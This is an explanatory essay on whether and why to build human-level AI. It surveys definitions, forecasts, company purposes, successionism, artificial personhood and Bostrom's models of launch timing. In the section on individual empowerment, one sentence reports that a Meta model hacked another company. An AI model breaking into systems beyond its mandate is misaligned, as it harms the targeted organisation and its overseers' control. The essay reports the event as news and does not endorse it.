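# Justifying the development of human-level AI and the purposes that could justify it

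## What does it mean to justify building human-level AI?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do the whole range of human mental work about as well as people do. It is also commonly called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though some writers define that term differently. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) traces the ambition to build it back at least to the Dartmouth conference of the mid-1950s, which gave the field its name. For decades it was mostly an academic hope, but several large companies now pursue it. *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that opposes the work, describes the leading companies' stated goal as AI general enough to do anything a human can do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both published aims of roughly that kind.

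To justify building human-level AI is to give a reason good enough to make building it permissible or right, given the drawbacks, the alternatives and the people who would bear the consequences. This involves asking both whether anyone should build such a system and for what purpose. Supporters expect it to bring cures, discoveries and abundance. Opponents fear that it will take away people's livelihoods, concentrate power in very few hands, or cause human extinction.

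### Definitions and the purposes inside them

Narrow AI does one task or works in one field, such as predicting protein structures. The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) spread in the 2000s as a contrast to narrow AI. According to the account that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reproduce, Shane Legg suggested the term in 2002 to two colleagues who needed a title for a book they were editing; the researcher Mark Gubrud had already used it in 1997. Superintelligence is AI much more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks.

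Superintelligence may follow soon after human-level AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that nothing makes progress stop at the human level. It cites the board game Go, where programs went within about a year from never having won a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. The institute expects weaker systems to have an odd mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, and stronger ones to fall well outside the human range. Go is a closed game with a clear winner, so it is at best weak evidence about work as a whole. But anyone who offers a reason for building human-level AI still has to say whether that reason holds if superintelligence soon follows.

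The choice of definition also implies a purpose. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This measures a machine by how well it does paid work compared with people, and it is hard to adopt that measure without already having a use in mind. Sitting with a dying parent counts only if someone is paid to do it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues repeat the objection that the definition ranks other kinds of work as less valuable, but they grant that OpenAI is unusually open about the values it has chosen.

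Some tests focus more on money. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed giving a machine $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn that into $1 million over several months. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) cite a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI set the threshold for AGI at $100 billion in profit. Hanna and Bender conclude that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of those trying to build it, or the mystique of a fringe ideology.

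That charge fits the profit threshold better than it fits *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which starts from the psychology of intelligence. It defines an AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% on this measure in 2025, with zero for storing new long-term memories. That score is out of date, but the paper's distinction between human-level AI, which it measures, and "economy-level" AI, which it doesn't, is still useful. A system could plausibly be one without being the other. For example, a machine might score 100% and know less about tax law than a tax lawyer, while another might do most paid office work with a patchy memory.

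The meaning of "human-level" also depends on which humans set the level. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that the term is a sociological comparison with no fixed reference point, because people differ by schooling, culture and available tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks on which to compare them. Definitions differ on whether physical work counts. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that this leaves out abilities such as walking. By contrast, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine must enter an ordinary American home and make coffee.

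Philosophers call a word like "intelligence" a thick concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. If so, even a technically careful definition will involve values, and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) treats the search for a value-free one as a trap. Building such systems can still be justified or criticized without a precise definition. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) declines to define AGI or superintelligence precisely because the considerations he raises don't depend on exactly where the line falls, and neither do many arguments on the other side. But a justification should describe the system it is for, since an argument for building a machine that reasons like an educated adult doesn't by itself justify building one that does accounting for less than any human accountant would charge.

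### How near such systems are

As of 2026, forecasters still place human-level AI in the future, but their estimates of when it will arrive differ by decades. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) are at the near end, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, all of them expect that 2027 will probably bring AI so good at AI research that a company would rather use it with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would exceed human level. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI itself accounts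 for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, is at the far end of the range. The median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it arrives, the median expert gave 2050 as the middle date, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate prediction, gave a middle date of 2047.

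This gap comes partly from the definitions. The survey asked about a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Timing also contributes, since the panel answered half a year before METR's estimate. While the survey was still open, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model completed software tasks that take human experts about 3.1 hours, with an 80% success rate. The median expert had expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The early dates also have a weakness, because they rely heavily on one estimate about one company, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any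 would overturn the conclusion.

People who build AI systems tend to expect more of them than the public does. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

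### Motive, purpose, justification, vision

Suppose that a company wants to dam a river, and that the reservoir would flood a valley where two thousand people live. The director's motive is to earn a bonus and get her name on the wall. The dam's purpose is what it should achieve, such as supplying electricity to the city downstream. A justification has to go beyond naming that purpose and give reasons good enough to make the dam permissible or right, even though the villagers would lose their homes and a wind farm might supply the same electricity. The company would offer a vision if it published an account of the region in thirty years' time, including where the villagers will live, who will get the cheap power and how the region will get to that point.

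A project's justification is distinct from its builder's motive, its purpose and the vision behind it. A vain director may be building a dam that the region badly needs, so her vanity is a reason to check her figures carefully, but it doesn't show that the dam is unjustified. The dam may also have an excellent purpose and still be unjustified because a wind farm would serve the same purpose. A vision can be detailed and attractive without explaining why a particular villager has to lose her house.

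Arguments about AI often conflate motive, purpose, vision and justification. Hanna and Bender criticize motives when they write that talk of AGI helps technology executives avoid accountability while they collect billions in investment. OpenAI states a purpose when it gives its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Its chief executive, Altman (2026), begins to sketch a vision when he foresees "a world with widespread flourishing" in *Our principles*. Someone could accept all three remarks and still not know whether building human-level AI is justified.

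### Research, building, release and speed

Developing human-level AI involves separate decisions about whether to do the research, whether to build the system, whether to use it, and how fast to proceed. A reason that supports one of these decisions may not support another.

Research is the study of how such systems might work, including how to make them safe. Many people who would hesitate to build human-level AI are glad to see others study it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known opponents of building it, also oppose some of the research. Bostrom reports that they want a global ban on advanced AI that extends to research into better algorithms. Discoveries about algorithms make the banned systems cheaper to build. Yet by Bostrom's reading, they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, so a person can oppose the research now and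 still accept its eventual goal.

Building human-level AI means producing a working system, whether or not customers ever use it. An unreleased system can still endanger people, and much of what worries Lifland and colleagues in their forecast would happen before release. The automated researcher they describe would work inside the company, improving the next model, and they think China could probably steal the recipe for training it and perhaps the model itself.

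OpenAI follows a strategy it calls iterative deployment, which Altman defends by arguing that society needs time to encounter, understand and adjust to each level of capability. He recalls that the company was once nervous about releasing its early model GPT-2, a worry he now calls misplaced. If he is right, there is reason to release systems in steps once they exist, but his argument doesn't address whether they should be built. Releasing a system is also different from publishing the science behind it, and OpenAI wrote in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it would publish.

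The pace of development also needs justifying, and this is the easiest part to overlook. The prospect of curing diseases is a reason to build human-level AI at some point. Building it this decade requires the further claim that waiting would do more harm than the added safety would prevent. Bostrom, who has tried to model that trade-off, finds that under many assumptions the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. In its charter, OpenAI worried that the late stages of AGI development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

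### Five tests

Most of what people say for or against building human-level AI bears on one of five questions, and the dam raises them all.

Whether a project is justified depends partly on whether its end is good. Supplying a city with electricity plainly is a good end. With human-level AI, the answer depends more on how the goal is specified, because outperforming humans at most paid work is an achievement that leaves open who would benefit. For example, cheap and excellent reading of X-rays would be good for patients but perhaps not for radiologists.

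Justifying a project by its benefits requires showing that the project is needed to achieve them. If a company proposes a reservoir to generate electricity, and wind turbines could supply the same power, it has made a case for electricity but not yet for the reservoir. Similarly, the cures and discoveries expected from general AI may not justify building it if narrow systems could supply them.

Justifying human-level AI involves asking whether the risk is proportionate. Planners of a dam weigh the chance that it bursts, and the number of people downstream, against the dam's benefits and the floods that would come without it. For AI, the most serious risk is catastrophe risk, the probability that building the system kills or permanently disempowers most or all people. Writers disagree about how to frame the comparison. Some liken launching superintelligence to Russian roulette, while Bostrom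 replies that it is closer to risky surgery on a patient with an otherwise fatal disease. The choice of analogy matters a good deal even before anyone estimates probabilities, because declining is safe in roulette but not in the surgery case.

Whether those affected have a say is a question of legitimacy, the right to make a decision that binds or endangers others, as distinct from making it well. A company might choose the perfect site for a dam and still have no right to flood the valley without asking the people who live there. Altman accepts something like this test when he writes that democratic processes, and not AI laboratories alone, should settle the key decisions about AI. People disagree about how much of a say those affected should have, and about whether builders or objectors bear the burden of proof. Someone who judges acts purely by their results will value consent as a guard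 against mistakes, while someone who thinks that people have rights over their own lives will consider its absence a wrong even if everything turns out well.

A promise offered as a justification also has to be believable. Villagers who are promised new houses will want to know who pays if the company goes bankrupt, and whether it kept its word in the last valley. OpenAI undertook to help a rival but left the details to "case-by-case agreements". In 2026 Altman promised openness about when and why the company's principles change. That openness is worth having, but in promising it he also conceded that the principles may change.

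Two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about proportion if they count different losses. An AI that killed everyone would end some eight billion lives and also prevent every later generation, and philosophers disagree about whether the second loss counts. On the person-affecting view, the only effects that count are those on people who exist or who will exist whatever we choose. Thornley notes in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* that such views typically imply that, all else equal, nobody ever has a duty to create extra people. On the impersonal view, the lives of possible future people count too, even if our choice decides whether they exist. Many people are drawn to the impersonal view by a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which is recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*. In this case, a community uses up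 its resources and leaves life far worse some centuries later. But the choice also changes who has children with whom and when, so the people living then would otherwise never have existed. If the community did wrong, it did so without making any of them worse off.

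## What purposes have been given for it?

People who want to build human-level AI have said that it will explain the mind, cure disease and speed up science, make everyone richer, protect humanity from other dangers, give individuals more power, earn profits or strengthen a country, and create worthy successors to humanity. Most builders name several of these purposes at once, but the purposes require different machines and different amounts of use. A system meant to explain the mind could stay in a laboratory, while one meant to make everyone richer has to be put to work outside it.

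### Early answers

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave one of the earliest reasons when he wrote that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of such a machine, which would now count as superintelligence. His abstract doesn't identify the threat to survival. He thought that designing the machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both, and he offered a theory of the brain adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb. He expected the first machine to contain vast artificial neural circuits, and machines to design all the later ones on principles he didn't try to guess.

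In August 2018 the Prague company GoodAI held a conference on human-level AI and asked five experts why anyone should build it. Futurism printed their answers in *Why Should We Bother Building Human-Level AI?* Kenneth Stanley and Ryota Kanai said it would help people understand themselves better. Tomas Mikolov wanted more efficient lives and a machine to guide humanity. Ben Goertzel called the project a great intellectual challenge with more potential for good than any invention except superhuman AI. Pavel Kordik said "To create a singularity, perhaps", meaning a runaway growth of machine intelligence. The answers are thin because the organisers had asked for quick replies, partly for fun, but it is still striking that nobody mentioned disease or poverty.

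### Understanding the mind

If Good was right that engineers must understand thought before they can build it, trying to build it would teach them something even if they failed. But engineers have since made capable AI without that understanding. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes training a model as closer to "growing" something than "building" it. His earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), suggests that studying AI may now help explain the brain. Researchers can experiment on an artificial network far more easily than on a living animal, and a mechanism they found in AI systems later turned up in the brains of mice.

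Understanding the mind benefits scientists, and later perhaps patients. This purpose is a good reason to study the networks that already exist, since the mouse finding came from systems well short of human level. Researchers might learn more from a machine that reasons as broadly as an adult, but they could do so without selling it to anyone, and this purpose doesn't settle what should happen to the machine afterwards.

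### What the companies say now

OpenAI's mission identifies all of humanity as the beneficiary but doesn't specify the benefit. The company has described AGI in different ways. Its charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, while OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI changed its mission statement six times in nine tax filings, and that the latest version doesn't mention safety. Willison (2026) compared the texts in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* and found that the company had replaced several sentences with one. OpenAI says it changed the wording to serve the same goal. A tax form is weak evidence of what a company intends, and OpenAI still promises safety elsewhere.

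Euronews (2026) found that the principles Altman published in April 2026 emphasized AGI less than the charter did. If this was a retreat, it was brief. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, set three goals: an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy, and "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. More importantly, in the April principles Altman didn't repeat the charter's promise to stop competing with a careful rival. He wrote only that OpenAI expects periods when it must collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts".

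Demis Hassabis long summed up Google DeepMind's plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else, which makes general intelligence a tool for whatever other purposes people have. Meta and Microsoft prefer to speak of superintelligence. Mark Zuckerberg promises "personal superintelligence" in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (2025). *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes a "humanist" kind for Microsoft, which would remain subordinate to people and tend to specialise. Anthropic's most detailed public account of the benefits is Amodei's 2024 essay.

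### Curing disease and speeding up science

Amodei's case for biology is the fullest argument any of these companies has made for a purpose. He assumes what he calls powerful AI, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The system could use a computer as a remote employee does and work alone on a task for days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

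Amodei imagines AI as a virtual biologist that chooses the experiments, directs laboratory robots or human assistants, and invents new methods. This is his answer to the many biologists who have doubted that AI can help them much, because it can analyse data but can't produce more or better data. He argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are new ways to measure or alter living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. The discoveries also tend to come late. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. If a lack of talent is holding such discoveries back,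 a huge supply of AI talent might speed them up at least tenfold and deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10.

He admits there are several bottlenecks. Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Data may be missing, and some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws, habits and physics also limit what geniuses can do. So he is very sceptical that a century of progress could happen in a single year, because too many things would have to go right the first time. Clinical trials worry him less, because a drug that works very well gets through them faster. For example, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months.

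By the end of the decade Amodei describes, medicine would prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. Amodei says he has no rigorous methodology for this list. He also notes that people might not know within the decade whether lifespans had doubled, so that promise would be especially hard to check.

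The weakest step in Amodei's argument seems to be the inference that discoveries came late because talent was scarce. One of his own examples is the mRNA vaccine, whose inventor had the idea but went for years without much support from other scientists. A country of geniuses might just have produced more neglected ideas. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around human obstacles over time. It may, but the pace would then depend on funders and regulators as well as on machines.

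The sick would gain the most, though not all equally or at once. Amodei guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, and he says this would take a huge effort in philanthropy and politics.

Suleyman wants similar cures from more specialised systems, which he thinks would be easier to contain. He reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved 85% of the difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes as puzzles, while doctors solved about 20% at best. The doctors had to work without colleagues or textbooks, so the gap probably overstates the system's advantage. Diagnosis is a small part of medicine, but if specialised systems can do the rest as well, the promise of cures is at least as strong a reason to build them as to build a country of geniuses.

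### Material abundance

The promise of abundance extends to everyone, but the accounts of how it would reach them are much less detailed. In these accounts, machines take over more of the work of research and production, so output rises and costs fall. Suleyman mentions an ambition to raise global growth to 10% a year. Amodei's "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in the developing world, half of it from economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in 5 to 10 years. It would take the full ten years, since 20% growth would raise his starting figure of about $2,000 a head to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, and only if the population stayed the same size.

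These accounts are vague about how people would get their share once employers no longer needed them. In 2024 Amodei argued that as long as AI does only 90% of a job, the remaining 10% becomes more valuable and keeps people in work. He expected this to stop being true in the long run. He suggested a universal basic income, or an economy of AI systems that hand out resources to humans, and said every such solution has "tons of possible problems". Altman writes that governments may need to consider new economic models, but he doesn't choose one.

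The economist Daron Acemoglu told The New Republic in *How Big Tech Is Ruining the Dream of AI* (2023) that the public can benefit from a technology either by owning it or because it leads to high wages and high employment. AI that replaces most human labour would rule out the second. Abundance for everyone would then depend on who owned the machines or how heavily governments taxed the owners, rather than on engineering.

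By 2026 Amodei was much less reassuring about this. *The Adolescence of Technology* calls AI a general substitute for human labour and repeats his prediction that it could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He now doubts that people could count on trading with AI systems, because if the systems were thousands of times more productive, even tiny transaction costs could make trading with humans pointless. He imagines personal fortunes well into the trillions of dollars and worries that democracy will fail if the economy no longer needs most citizens. He describes his remedies, which include philanthropy and progressive taxation, as ways to buy time. He still expects very fast growth, and now presents 10–20% a year as possible for the economy in general, having earlier described 20% as a dream for poor countries.

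### Protection from other dangers

Good's appeal to survival has modern versions. Altman wants defences that work against any pathogen and AI that finds and fixes weaknesses in important software. Both would benefit nearly everyone. But he proposes them because capable models may make it easier to create pathogens and attack software, so they are better reasons for using AI defensively once it exists than for creating it. Protection could justify building human-level AI only if it covered dangers that people would face even if no one built it, such as natural pandemics.

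Altman and Pachocki give a similar reason for automating AI research. They believe they will need to use AI systems to make enough progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI to act as people intend, and they think such systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. This argument assumes that somebody will build very capable AI regardless, since otherwise there would be no need for an automated researcher to make it safe. Amodei states that assumption openly when he calls stopping the technology "fundamentally untenable". Altman and Pachocki are less categorical, since they want an international organisation that could help slow development when safety requires it.

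### More power for individuals

In 2025 Zuckerberg said Meta planned to give everyone a superintelligence that knew them well and helped them pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with the plans of unnamed rivals who, he said, wanted to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity living "on a dole". OpenAI now says something similar. Altman and Pachocki write that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want," and they see deciding what is worth doing as a key long-term role for people.

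Zuckerberg returned to the theme in August 2026 in a letter, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, where he asks who will have access to superintelligence and what people will direct it towards. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) reports that he finds it "inherently problematic" to claim that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power is safe. There is some historical support for his view, but wide access also spreads the ability to do harm. The letter's timing was also awkward. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that it came days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

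Giving people access to a system doesn't give them control of it. If one landlord owned a whole town and gave every family a better flat at a low rent, the landlord could still raise the rent or change the locks. Similarly, a company that gave everyone a personal superintelligence would still train the model, run the servers and set the terms. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that Altman contrasts power held by a few companies with power spread among users, and doesn't present a variety of competing providers as an alternative. Amodei, whose company is one of those few, lists AI companies among those who might misuse AI to seize power, because they could use their products to "brainwash" their customers.

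Some kinds of power are also relative. If both parents in a custody dispute have superhuman lawyers, neither gains an advantage.

The account of personal superintelligence also leaves out who would pay for it. In its 2025 statement, Meta imagines glasses that see what the wearer sees and hear what the wearer hears throughout the day. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* (2026) counts 23 uses of "balance of power" in Zuckerberg's later letter and none of "advertising", although Meta earned $59.36 billion from advertising in a single quarter. An assistant that knew its user's hopes and habits would be worth a great deal to advertisers, and users would want to know whose goals it served when theirs conflicted with the advertisers'.

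Suleyman also promises an AI companion to everyone who wants one. It would push back when that was in the user's interest, and support human relationships without replacing them. These commitments are more specific than a promise to empower people. But the companion fits awkwardly with his preference for specialised systems, because a system that helps someone learn, work and feel supported needs knowledge of most areas of life.

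### Profit and national strength

Companies usually present profit as a means to a larger goal. OpenAI wrote in its charter that it would need "substantial resources" to fulfil its mission, and Altman attributes its enormous purchases of computing power to a belief in universal prosperity. The Decoder interprets his principles as partly a rationale for such decisions. Profit directly benefits investors. Microsoft holds 27% of OpenAI after investing $13.8 billion, according to Fortune. Profit can be some evidence of a wider benefit, since customers rarely pay for things that are useless to them. But a sale reflects only what the buyer and seller gain, and the system may also endanger other people.

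Amodei defends national strength as a purpose more explicitly. In 2024 he proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply of chips, develop AI quickly and hold back its adversaries. The coalition would use AI for military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually, even its rivals would be better off joining. He hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the period when liberal democracy seemed to have won.

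Unlike a cure, which can in principle help everybody, military superiority requires somebody to be inferior. People at home and in rival countries would have to trust the coalition to use its advantage well. Amodei thinks AI naturally favours health, but he sees no strong reason to believe that it naturally favours democracy or peace. *The Adolescence of Technology* also warns that governments could turn the same tools on their own citizens, and it rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. Amodei also calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very hard to restrain. If he is right, the money and power at stake are a reason to check the builders' other arguments with particular care.

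### Worthy successors to humanity

Some people think the best outcome would be for AI to inherit the future. In 2014 Elon Musk wrote that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is a small program that loads a computer's main system and is then no longer needed. By 2025 Musk thought it increasingly likely that this was humanity's role. Ginevra Davis, in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* (2026), finds something like awe in his later remark. She argues that being a bootloader isn't necessarily bad, because humans do it for one another all the time, citing immigrants who came through Ellis Island.

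A serious ethical argument for this view starts from the premise that what makes humanity valuable is its capacity for understanding, love, joy and the appreciation of beauty. None of these requires a human body, so digital minds that had these capacities to a greater degree could be worthy heirs. Parents often hope their children will surpass them, and few people would want evolution to have stopped before humans appeared. On this view, the main beneficiaries are the successors. Humans would build them and hand over resources and decisions to them, and the result would be a flourishing civilisation in which humans were marginal or absent.

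Existing people can object that this gives them no reason to agree. A woman who expects to lose her home, her influence or her life gains nothing from the happiness of a machine that would not otherwise have existed. On the person-affecting view, that happiness doesn't count in favour of creating the machine at all. A defender could reply that people often make sacrifices for things that will outlast them, and someone who cares about the successors does have a reason to welcome them. But that gives no reason to a neighbour who cares about his grandchildren and would share the danger. Davis's comparison with immigrants differs here, because the immigrants chose to leave home and did not commit the rest of their village to the voyage.

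The impersonal view is more favourable to replacing humans with AI successors, because it counts the lives of possible future minds. Even then, the argument depends on the successors having lives that are good for them, and nobody knows how to establish that in advance. It also needs a reason why humans should be replaced when they might share the future with such minds.

People can want to build superintelligence quickly without wanting it to replace the human race. Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead!* criticises Bostrom severely for his conclusions about timing, but distinguishes him from "AI successionists", who do favour replacement. Bostrom argues for speed on the grounds that people alive today could gain from it.

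### What created minds would be owed

The other purposes treat AI as something to use. A country of geniuses would work around the clock without wages or the right to leave, which would be alarming if its members were persons rather than tools.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that AI systems could become persons without being sentient, that is, without having experiences that feel good or bad. They rely on the political philosopher John Rawls, for whom a person in questions of justice is anyone with two capacities: a sense of justice and a conception of the good (roughly, an idea of what is worth pursuing in life). They argue that neither capacity requires feelings. A system would need to hold both stably over time, but it would need only about the general competence of an ordinary human. They don't think that current systems qualify or that future ones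 will develop the capacities spontaneously, so developers would probably have to design for them.

An obvious objection is that nothing can matter to a being that feels nothing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that anyone who treated people merely as subjects of pleasure and pain would badly wrong them, and that human dignity rests on the ability to reason and to choose a way of life. This shows that feelings aren't all that matters about persons, but it doesn't by itself show that a being without feelings can be wronged. Their other argument is political. Citizens disagree deeply about the nature of consciousness, and Rawls wanted a conception of the person that people could share despite such disagreements.

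They consider four responses: adding sentience to Rawls's definition, abandoning the definition, giving artificial persons the same rights as humans, or accepting them as persons and working out afresh what each kind owes the other. They tentatively prefer the last. Identical rights would soon cause trouble, since artificial persons would differ from humans in what makes them the same individual over time and in what they need to go on existing. For example, if an owner could make a million copies of an artificial person the day before an election, it would be hard to give each copy a vote.

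This possibility is a difficulty for Suleyman's promise of a "subordinate, controllable AI" and his slogan that humans matter more than AI. A LessWrong user who shared his essay, in a post also titled *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, welcomed it as an honest attempt to grapple with the future but worried that Suleyman would end up denying any valid ethical concerns about how people treat digital minds. Subordination is much easier to defend if developers avoid creating persons. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar want governments and AI companies to decide deliberately whether to move towards or away from artificial persons. A company that wanted only cures or cheap energy would have good reason to leave the two capacities out, while anyone hoping for worthy successors would probably have to build them in.

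## Can the benefits outweigh a risk of catastrophe?

Longer lives would be worth a great deal to the people who got them, and a catastrophe might kill those same people. If only they count, the benefits and the risk can both be measured in years of life and compared. Bostrom has worked out this calculation in the most detail. He adopts the person-affecting view for the purpose and leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as digital minds with moral status. He claims only that the person-affecting view may be one component of a more plausible view, not that it is correct.

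### The surgery analogy

In Bostrom's surgery analogy, a patient with advanced heart disease can expect to live several more months without an operation. Her risk of dying each day is small, but it adds up. Bypass surgery would expose her to a much larger risk all at once, but would give her many healthier years if it succeeded. Her decision depends on how she feels about risk, how much she values distant years, how much better she would feel afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available. Bostrom thinks humanity is in a similar position, because about 170,000 people die every day and nearly everyone now alive will die within several decades.

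The surgery analogy is useful because it takes into account the harm of doing nothing, but it is misleading in other ways. When a patient dies in surgery, other people survive, whereas a failed launch of superintelligence might kill everyone. Most of the people who would bear the risk also aren't ill, and a healthy 20-year-old has far more to lose than a patient with months to live.

### Launching now or never

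Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left, roughly the global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With superintelligence, he assumes rejuvenation medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

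If the launch kills everyone with probability p, the average person can expect (1 − p) × 1,400 more years. This is more than the 40 expected without it as long as p is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Bostrom told a reader that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" on this basis, since the model shows only that life expectancy would go up. The threshold also depends heavily on how many years superintelligence would add. If it raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

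The general version uses hazards, meaning yearly risks of death. Let m₀ be the hazard before launch and m₁ the hazard after a successful one. A constant hazard of m gives a life expectancy of 1/m, so m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching immediately then raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

p < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

If life became twice as good as well as lasting 60 years, the threshold would rise from 33% to 67%.

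### Waiting for a safer launch

Most people who worry about a launch want to wait until it is safer rather than rule it out forever, but people die in the meantime. The following derivation is a simplified illustration.

Suppose that safety research makes the risk p fall continuously at a rate k, so that k = 0.1 means a fall of roughly 10% a year. Waiting one more year has three effects on the average person:

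- She lives that year, which is worth 1.
- The launch becomes safer by about k × p, and each unit of safety is worth 1/m₁ years, so she gains k × p/m₁.
- She may die before the launch, with probability m₀, and would then lose the (1 − p)/m₁ years she could have expected from it.

She should wait as long as the two gains exceed the loss. They are equal when

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k),

and that is the level of risk at which to launch. An appendix to Bostrom's paper contains the same rule in the form of a waiting time, t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)], where p₀ is the starting risk and r takes the place of k.

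If the starting risk is 50% and k = 0.1, waiting a year gains about 71 expected years of life and loses 17.5, so waiting is clearly better. Launching becomes the better choice once the risk has fallen to 19%, which takes about 9.5 years. (Bostrom gives 9.4 years because he assumes the risk falls by exactly 10% a year, which is a continuous rate of about 0.105.) About a fifth of the people alive at the start would die before the launch, but average remaining life expectancy would still rise from 700 years to about 900. With k = 1, the risk falls from 50% to the launch level of 2.4% in about 3 years. With k = 0.01, waiting a year gains only 8 expected years and still loses 17.5, so the best choice is to launch immediately, despite the 50% risk.

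In Bostrom's model, both very fast and very slow progress on safety favour an early launch, and the longest waits are best when progress is in between. Fast progress soon removes the danger, and when progress is slow, people die during a wait that barely reduces the risk. This has the awkward implication that a developer who was bad at safety research could cite its own lack of progress as a reason to launch. That reasoning fails only when the starting risk is very high, such as 99% with no progress, in which case it is best never to launch.

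### How the assumptions move the date

Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. The table gives the best waiting time for three combinations of starting risk and yearly progress. Each row keeps the assumptions of the row above it.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
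| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years | None |
| Diminishing returns to extra life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

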